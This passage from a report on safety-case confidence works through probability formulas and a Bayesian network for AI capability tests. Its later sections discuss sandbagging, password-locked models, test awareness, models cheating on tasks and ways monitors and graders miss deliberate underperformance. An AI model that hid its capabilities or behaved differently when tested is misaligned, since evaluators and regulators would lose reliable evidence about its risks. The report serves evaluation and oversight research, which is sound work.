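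The formula for partitioned subclaims has a more serious limitation. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That average is correct if the parent claim is that the system will handle the next emergency, and that emergency will be one of these three kinds. But if the parent claim is that engineers have eliminated every hazard, all three subclaims must be true, and confidence in it cannot exceed 80%.

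### Testing the reply to the counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that none of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples affects their method. Their main reason is that assessors check the argument for soundness first. If nineteen hazards had strong evidence and one had almost none, the assessors would not accept the claim about that one as true, so they would repair the argument before calculating anything.

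They do not need this defence for the example in which distrust of the hazard list hardly changed the result. Their method treats the list's completeness as a sideclaim, so it multiplies the result by the confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards and 0.01% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 0.009%, whereas the network by Zhao and colleagues gives 86.4%.

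Another counterexample is harder to answer. Suppose a safety claim depends on two subclaims, one for each hazard, with confidence of 95% and 50%. Averaging gives 72.5%. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

| Argument | Average | Fréchet bounds if every subclaim must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims at 95% and 50% | 72.5% | 45% to 50% |
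| Ten subclaims at 95%, one at 50% | 90.9% | 0% to 50% |
| Ten subclaims at 95%, one at 80% | 93.6% | 30% to 80% |

Both of the original averages are impossible if the parent claim needs every subclaim, because the parent claim then can't be more likely to be true than the weak subclaim, which has a 50% chance. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that nobody would judge a 50% subclaim true, but they give no threshold for that judgement. They also apply their cumulative formula to subclaims at 48% and 56%, although they were reworking another team's figures there.

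A strict threshold would reduce the error without removing it. The last row of the table replaces the 50% subclaim with one at 80%, a level from Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a partitioned argument. The average is still almost 14 percentage points above the highest possible figure.

Their other reply is that a partitioned argument divides naturally, so the number of subclaims is not arbitrary. They add that confidence would adjust if someone divided the subclaims differently, just as a tenth of a test campaign gives less confidence than the whole. That comparison applies to dividing the evidence, whereas the counterexample divides the claim. An assessor who is 95% confident that ten smaller claims are *all* true must be at least 95% confident in each.

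Weighting deals with this part of the objection better. If the first hazard carries half the risk and its ten parts share that half, the weighted average stays at 72.5% however finely the analyst divides the hazard, but that is still above the 50% limit. For a claim that holds only if all its parts hold, an assessor could avoid the problem by adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences instead of averaging.

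### When the inputs already ignore the cause

The Fréchet bounds hold for any dependence between the claims, but only if each input accounts for every relevant doubt. The table applies them to three examples from earlier sections, using inputs that omit some effect of the shared cause.

| Example | Inputs | Calculated lower bound | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four modules, each judged on the assumption that the compiler is sound | 0.98 each | 0.920 | 0.843 |
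| Two unrelated claims, tested by the same method, each judged on its own test | 0.872 each | 0.743 | 0.716 |
| Tests and verification that rely on one specification, each judged alone | 0.90 and 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In all three, the correct figure is below a bound that is supposed to be safe. The first calculation omits the doubt about the compiler, and each input to the second omits the result of the other test. Given both passes, confidence in each claim is 0.821, and the bounds for the pair are 0.642 and 0.821, which do contain the correct figure.

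The third example uses the bound for alternative lines of support, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a conservative limit when an assessor cannot justify assuming independence. The bound fails here because 0.90 is the confidence after the tests alone, before the passed verification lowers confidence in the specification. The formula for diverse support would give 0.97, even further from the correct 0.80.

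The assessor has to think about the shared cause to get the inputs right, even though the bounds seemed to make that unnecessary. The bounds also don't help identify the cause. The range for four modules would be 0.768 to 0.942 whether they shared a compiler, a programmer or nothing, so it gives the maker no reason to inspect the compiler.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for steps where the claims depend on each other in complicated ways. In their software testing network, described earlier, a faulty system passes its tests 14% of the time, partly because the test oracle is poor. Since the oracle is hard to check directly, they add a node for whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to expose errors. If the company starts testing only when it has high confidence that the specification is testable, the 14% falls to 7.6%. (Their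 report gives 13% instead of 7.6%, which does not follow from its tables.) A network can therefore help identify checks that would make the tests more useful.

They do not think software can derive such a network from the argument, because the argument does not contain the dependencies. They expect assessors to find out whether a step needs a network by drawing one. That advice helps an assessor who already suspects a problem, but nothing in their default method would prompt anyone else to draw a network.

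### A calculation for an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the product and the sum of doubts to part of a cyber inability case based on the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template treats novel cyberattacks separately, relying on monitoring after release, because testers cannot measure a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody yet understands. The part analysed in the paper claims that the developer would detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The results therefore concern the response to an attack and do not show how much confidence capability tests can provide.

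The researchers chose these inputs for illustration:

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within a day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three steps follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

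Multiplying the last column gives 0.17. (The 21.8% that Bloomfield and Rushby calculate for this example leaves out the final row.) The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The upper bound is 0.6, from the evidence about monitoring. If the dependence is unknown, the confidence could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

The researchers also asked how much confidence the developer would need in each of the seven parts to reach 95% overall. If all seven are equal, each needs about 99.3%, whether calculated from the product (the seventh root of 0.95, or 0.9927) or the sum of doubts (1 − 0.05/7, or 0.9929). The researchers think this level would be extremely hard to reach for claims about future attacks and a company's future decisions. A complete case would have many more parts, and with seventy, each would need about 99.93%. The researchers also warn that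 even 95% overall may be too little for a high-risk system.

These requirements depend heavily on how much of the doubt comes from a shared cause. If one cause accounted for all of it, 95% confidence in each part would be enough. Raising the requirement from 95% to 99.3% cuts the acceptable doubt about each part by a factor of about seven, from 5% to 0.7%.

The researchers acknowledge that their calculations leave out the budget, team and research insights that the three steps may share. A skilled team would probably carry out all three steps well, which would make the product too low. A fixed budget could make the product too high if the assessor did not know how the company had divided the money, since money spent on monitoring is not available for emergency procedures. The sum of doubts allows for both possibilities, but with these inputs it gives a confidence of only 0.

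They use the product to help decide which of two doubts to investigate first. One is that novel attacks have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure might keep the model online despite the emergency procedure. In their illustration, resolving the doubt about detection raises overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and resolving the doubt about managers raises it to 0.20. The sum of doubts stays at 0 either way, so it could not rank them.

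The researchers then calculate a priority score for each doubt. They add the probability that the doubt is justified to the gain in confidence from resolving it, and divide the total by the effort required.

| Doubt | Probability | Gain | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks may go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers may not withdraw the model | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

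The gain is so much smaller than the probability that it has little influence on these scores, so the researchers recommend testing different weights. They also acknowledge that the method treats doubts as independent, although one doubt may be more likely to be justified if another is, and one investigation may provide evidence about both. For example, if the same overstretched team ran the monitoring and the emergency procedure, checking its staffing could be the best place to start, but the team would not appear in the table.

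## A network for shared evaluators and shared elicitation in AI capability tests

The confidence figures in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cover only the monitoring for novel cyberattacks. For known attacks, the template by Goemans and colleagues relies on capability tests, where a low score has to show that the model cannot give an attacker much help. But a score may also be low because testers failed to bring out what the model can do or scored the model wrongly. Either mistake could affect every test in the case.

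Developers still base safety arguments on what their models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such claims can quickly become outdated. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic applied lighter safety rules to older models such as Claude Opus 4 because it judged that they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Its newer models can handle far more complex scientific tasks, so the company has tightened the rules.

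### What a low score has to show

In the template, the test results, backed by an independent review, support the claim that the model scored below the threshold. A separate claim is that the testers did not underelicit, meaning they brought out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires. Goemans and colleagues divide this second claim into one that rules out "prosaic" underelicitation, in which the testers did not try hard enough, and one that rules out sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

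How hard the testers should try depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, the testers would stop only when no known technique was likely to produce another large improvement.

Evidence from fine-tuning supports both parts of the claim. If the training examples were poor, fine-tuning might miss capabilities that the testers had overlooked as well as ones that the model was hiding, so both parts would lose support together. The template sets out this reasoning for only one kind of test, but a full case would repeat it for each set of tasks, and the same team would probably do most of the elicitation.

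"Adequate" capability elicitation is hard to define exactly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort of a motivated bad actor as its standard. It adds that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, so they have no clear point at which to stop. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative.

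The network also needs a definition of "capable". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Test scores measure performance, while an inability argument is about competence. *Position* (2025) outlines four theories of capability and shows that they give incomparable results. One of the theories adds hidden variables for world knowledge and retrieval, so using a single yes/no variable for capability is a modelling choice.

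### Published networks of AI risk

Several researchers have proposed using Bayesian networks to assess AI risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls them particularly promising for overlapping routes to harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, would use them to estimate how close a model is to an intolerable level of cyber risk.

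The most developed example is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network starts from a benchmark score, defined as the hardest task an AI agent can complete in a single attempt. The score affects the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. It is therefore a shared cause that accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

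In these networks the score is a root node, so the graph does not show why it is high or low. An analyst can express uncertainty about the model's capabilities by replacing the single score with a range of possible scores, but the range does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Allowing only one attempt is a form of weak capability elicitation. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

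These networks reason forwards from a score to harm. An inability argument has to reason backwards, from scores to the capability that produced them.

### From low scores back to capability

The following network is an invented illustration, not a published model.

```
  Capability elicitation      Model       Evaluator
        adequate?            capable?     reliable?
            |                   |             |
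            +-------------------+-------------+
            |                   |             |
            v                   v             v
       Test 1 score        Test 2 score   Test 3 score
```

Each of the three variables at the top has an arrow to every score. Once an assessor knows all three variables, one score gives no further information about another. The graph has no arrow from capability to capability elicitation, so it leaves out sandbagging for now.

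Suppose that an assessor starts out 50% confident that the model is incapable, gives a 20% probability to inadequate capability elicitation, and takes the evaluator to be reliable. A test produces a low score with probability 0.95 if the model is incapable or the capability elicitation is inadequate. If the model is capable and the capability elicitation is adequate, the probability is 0.1. A capable model therefore scores low with probability

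0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27,

and one low score raises confidence in inability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 77.9%. The table shows what happens if further tests use the same capability elicitation and also score low.

| Low scores | Confidence in inability | The same, if wrongly treated as independent | Probability that capability elicitation was inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
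| 1 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.5% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 83.3% | over 99.99% | 33.3% |

Ten low scores are worth hardly more than two. The reason lies in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is incapable divided by its probability if the model is capable. For n low scores it is

0.95ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ).

The second term in the denominator soon becomes negligible, but the first shrinks no faster than the numerator. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1/0.2, or 5. Even odds can rise to at most 5 to 1, a probability of 83.3%.

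In general, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the probability that elicitation was inadequate. An assessor who starts at 50% and wants 95% confidence from low scores alone needs that probability to be below 5.3%, or below 1.0% for 99% confidence.

The limit depends just as much on the assessor's initial confidence that the model lacks the capability. If that confidence is only 20%, perhaps because newer models are more likely to be capable, the limit falls to 55.6%. Evidence from outside the tests can raise the limit. Feakins and colleagues, who want safety cases to cover decisions made during development, suggest that AI developers could alter training to restrict dangerous capabilities. If knowing that a developer had done this raised initial confidence to 80%, the limit would rise to 95.2%.

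The limit assumes that inadequate elicitation makes a capable model score exactly like an incapable one on every test. If a capable model under inadequate elicitation scored low with probability 0.7 rather than 0.95, two low scores would give 89.5% confidence and ten would give 99.1%. Repeating tests is then worthwhile, because a capable model will eventually succeed at one. The limit applies to flaws that could spoil the whole set of tests, such as a missing tool that every task requires.

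### A second method or a second evaluator

Eliciting the model's abilities with a second method can raise the limit. Suppose each method is inadequate with probability 0.2.

| Low scores | One method | Two methods that fail independently | Two methods that both fail with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (one by each method) | 82.7% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Four (two by each method) | 83.3% | 95.8% | 90.7% |
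| Limit | 83.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% |

Even if the two methods share some weaknesses, one test by each gives more confidence than any number of tests by the first method alone. When both are used, the limit on confidence depends on the probability that both fail, which is 0.04 if they fail independently.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a reason to use different kinds of elicitation methods. If a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, no test of its behaviour can expose the difference unless the model is changed. Prompts leave the model unchanged, so they can expose a hidden capability only where the imitation is imperfect. Fine-tuning a model or adding random noise to it changes the model, so these methods can reveal what prompts cannot. Two sets of prompts may therefore share more weaknesses than prompts and fine-tuning do.

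Now suppose the evaluator also has a 0.1 probability of being unreliable, and that an unreliable evaluator reports a low score with probability 0.95 whatever the model can do. If all failures are independent, adding a second evaluator raises the limit by a different amount than adding a second method.

| Design | Chance that a capable model escapes detection however many tests there are | Limit on confidence |
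|---|---|---|
| One method, one evaluator | 0.280 | 78.1% |
| One method, two evaluators | 0.208 | 82.8% |
| Two methods, one evaluator | 0.136 | 88.0% |
| Two methods, two evaluators, one method each | 0.078 | 92.7% |
| Two methods, two evaluators, both using both methods | 0.050 | 95.3% |

Hiring an outside evaluator who repeats the developer's method helps least, because the method is more in doubt than the evaluator. The last two rows involve the same people and methods but differ in how the work is divided. When both evaluators use both methods, one good evaluator and one good method are enough, whereas when each uses only one, the good method may be wasted on a bad evaluator.

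To draw the network's arrows, an assessor must know who designed, ran and scored each test. Records like those Hobbs and colleagues attached to their railway evidence would supply this information.

### Tasks the model should pass

Testers can also check their capability elicitation directly by including a control task that the model should be able to complete. This task does not measure the dangerous capability itself. Suppose the model passes the control task with probability 0.9 if the capability elicitation is adequate and 0.3 if it is not.

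| Evidence | Probability that capability elicitation was inadequate | Confidence in inability |
|---|---|---|
| Two low scores | 33.1% | 82.7% |
| Two low scores, control passed | 14.2% | 92.0% |
| Two low scores, control failed | 77.6% | 61.0% |

Low scores on everything can therefore leave a safety argument weaker than low scores on the dangerous tasks alone. After a failed control, most of the probability is on an explanation that makes the other results worthless as evidence. In Littlewood and Wright's two-legged argument, a passed verification lowered confidence for much the same reason.

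The control has to be hard enough that the model fails it when capability elicitation is poor. As with the pressure gauge that might pass any part, a check is most useful when a bad instrument would give a different result from a good one. If the model would still pass 85% of the time under poor elicitation, a pass raises the limit only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

In this network, confidence cannot fall below its initial 50%, because an incapable model is always at least as likely as a capable one to score low. Sandbagging removes that guarantee, because only a model that has a capability can hide it. The graph therefore needs an arrow from capability to capability elicitation. Suppose the probability of inadequate capability elicitation is 0.3 for a capable model and 0.1 for an incapable one, which still averages 0.2. Two low scores then give 76.5% confidence, and a failed control lowers it to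 43.2%. The limit on confidence also falls, to 76.9%, because it depends on the probability for a capable model, which is now 0.3.

A passed control is weaker evidence against sandbagging than against careless testing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that researchers have shown frontier models can follow instructions to underperform selectively. A model that did this could pass every harmless control and still fail the dangerous tasks.

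### Where the numbers could come from

**Gains from better capability elicitation.** A developer could roughly estimate how often capability elicitation is inadequate by retesting older models that once scored low, using newer prompts, tools and training, and counting how many now exceed the threshold. The average gain in score would be less informative, because a gain's importance depends on how close the model was to the threshold. If later gains followed a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model 15 points below the threshold would have a 31% chance of crossing it, and a model 30 points below would have a 2.3% chance. A network that records both scores as "low" discards this difference. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds partly to leave a margin for such gains.

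Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which have a known capability but imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers the hidden capability. A developer could give its test team a mixture of locked and genuinely weak models, without saying which were which, and see how often the team found the hidden capability.

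In such trials, the team would have to find 56 hidden capabilities in a row to show with 95% statistical confidence that it misses fewer than 5.3% of them, the figure needed above, and about 300 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. The result would apply only to hidden capabilities like those in the trials, and a capability that the developer locked artificially may be easier to recover than one that a model learned to conceal.

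**Deliberate underperformance.** Clinical psychologists have long used tests to detect people who fake the loss of memory or other abilities. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance level, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,300 attempts.

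*Below-Chance Blindness* looked for below-chance scores in small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so this check did not reveal the underperformance. A below-chance score would still be a strong warning, but its absence is weak evidence of honesty. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses only behaviour to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, which would suit outside evaluators without access to a model's parameters.

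Another check is to add noise to the model, which normally lowers its performance. If the noisy version scores higher than the original, the noise has probably disrupted something that was suppressing the model's performance. As this explanation predicts, noise does not appreciably raise a locked model's score when the model already has its password. The rise in score may be smaller on harder tasks, where noise can also damage the capability itself.

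A model that recognises a test could behave differently from how it would in use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The network needs the probability that a model both recognises a test and underperforms, which can be lower than the rate of awareness because a model may recognise a test and still do its best. If a capable model recognised tests half the time and underperformed in one tenth of those cases, the probability of a misleading result would be 5%. Developers could estimate this probability by giving the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, although the comparison would fail if the model noticed signs that the testers had overlooked.

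**Errors by automated graders.** A simple program can score a hacking puzzle with a hidden token, because the model either finds the token or does not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* rejected benchmarks graded by a language model, so that a given score would always mean the same thing. Open-ended tasks, such as planning an experiment, are harder to score without human or AI judgement.

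High agreement between two AI graders does not show that either is reliable. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs, and two graders both miss the same 40 successes but mark every other run correctly. They agree on all 1,000 runs while missing 80% of the successes. To estimate the shared error, someone has to check a sample of runs independently and count how often both graders miss the same success.

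The same concern applies when models review assessments. In Anthropic's report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the misalignment risk assessment. If a model also graded the tests behind an assessment it reviewed, one blind spot could affect both the grades and the review, and the two would need a common parent in the network.

If two evaluators test the same models and reach different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for how often evaluators err. Agreement is harder to interpret, as it is with graders, because both may be wrong. Goemans and colleagues count following external guidelines as evidence of adequate capability elicitation. Guidelines probably improve the average quality of evaluators' work, but they also make it more alike. Suppose common guidelines halved each evaluator's chance of inadequate elicitation from 20% to 10%, but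 made the two always fail together. The limit on confidence would then fall from 96.2% to 90.9%.

A single scoring decision can change a whole set of results. Suppose an evaluator is estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The model cheats on some of the tasks. In this invented case, the estimate is 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, 70 hours if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 250 hours if cheating counts as success.

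An inability argument that required a time horizon below 40 hours would succeed with the first figure and fail with the other two. More tasks might make each estimate more precise without bringing the three closer together. In a network, the treatment of cheating would be a parent of every score it affects. The assessor knows which rule the evaluator used but is unsure what a cheating run shows about the model's ability. The model may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may be able to but have cheated because that was easier.

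### Choosing a test and setting a release threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. They accept that most risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But they warn that modelling the dependence can add quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and nobody could estimate a separate relationship for each.

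The network for capability tests partly avoids this problem by using a few common parents instead of a relationship for every pair. Uncertainty about the parents still matters, though. With one method, only the average probability of failure counts, so the limit is 83.3% whether the assessor thinks the probability is definitely 20% or equally likely to be 5% or 35%. With two methods that have the same unknown failure rate, learning that one has failed suggests that the other is poor too, and the limit falls from 96.2% to 94.1%.

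Whether the numbers are good enough depends on what the assessor wants to know. The table shows three possible next steps after two low scores, for different probabilities that the first method was inadequate. The second method is equally likely to fail, and fails independently of the first.

| Evidence | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low scores | 94.3% | 82.7% | 71.1% |
| A third low score by the same method | 95.1% | 83.3% | 71.4% |
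| A passed control task | 97.3% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| A low score by the second method | 99.1% | 94.4% | 84.2% |

In every column, repeating the first method adds the least. Experts who disagreed widely about the probability could still agree on this, but not on release. If the release rule required 90% confidence, two low scores would be enough at a probability of 5% but not at 20%.

The workshop paper similarly distinguishes choosing priorities, for which rough estimates may be adequate, from setting or enforcing a threshold, which may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound on risk. It also notes that the usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with events, but the catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate have not happened.

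There is still a reasonable case for numerical thresholds. Jackson and colleagues point out that many developers' thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which are open to interpretation. They also object to strict cut-offs that treat a model as risky on one side and safe on the other. A probability would make the judgement explicit, and developers could update it as new evidence arrived. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that society has to decide what level of risk is intolerable, rather than deriving it from statistics, and they recommend further research on validating the networks before anyone relies on them.

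A numerical release rule would also give developers a reason to choose favourable inputs. Under a 90% rule, a developer starting from even odds could never qualify by low scores alone if the probability of inadequate capability elicitation were 12%, but could if it were 10%. Few people could distinguish between those two figures using the evidence now likely to be available, and the developer would often be the one estimating the probability.

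A regulator could still use the network to challenge a claim of high confidence. If a developer reported 99% confidence that a model lacked a capability, based on low scores alone, the regulator could work out how likely the developer must think it is that the tests would miss that capability. Starting from even odds that the model has the capability, the chance of it staying hidden throughout the tests if present would have to be less than about 1%. The regulator could then ask to see the trials that support that figure.
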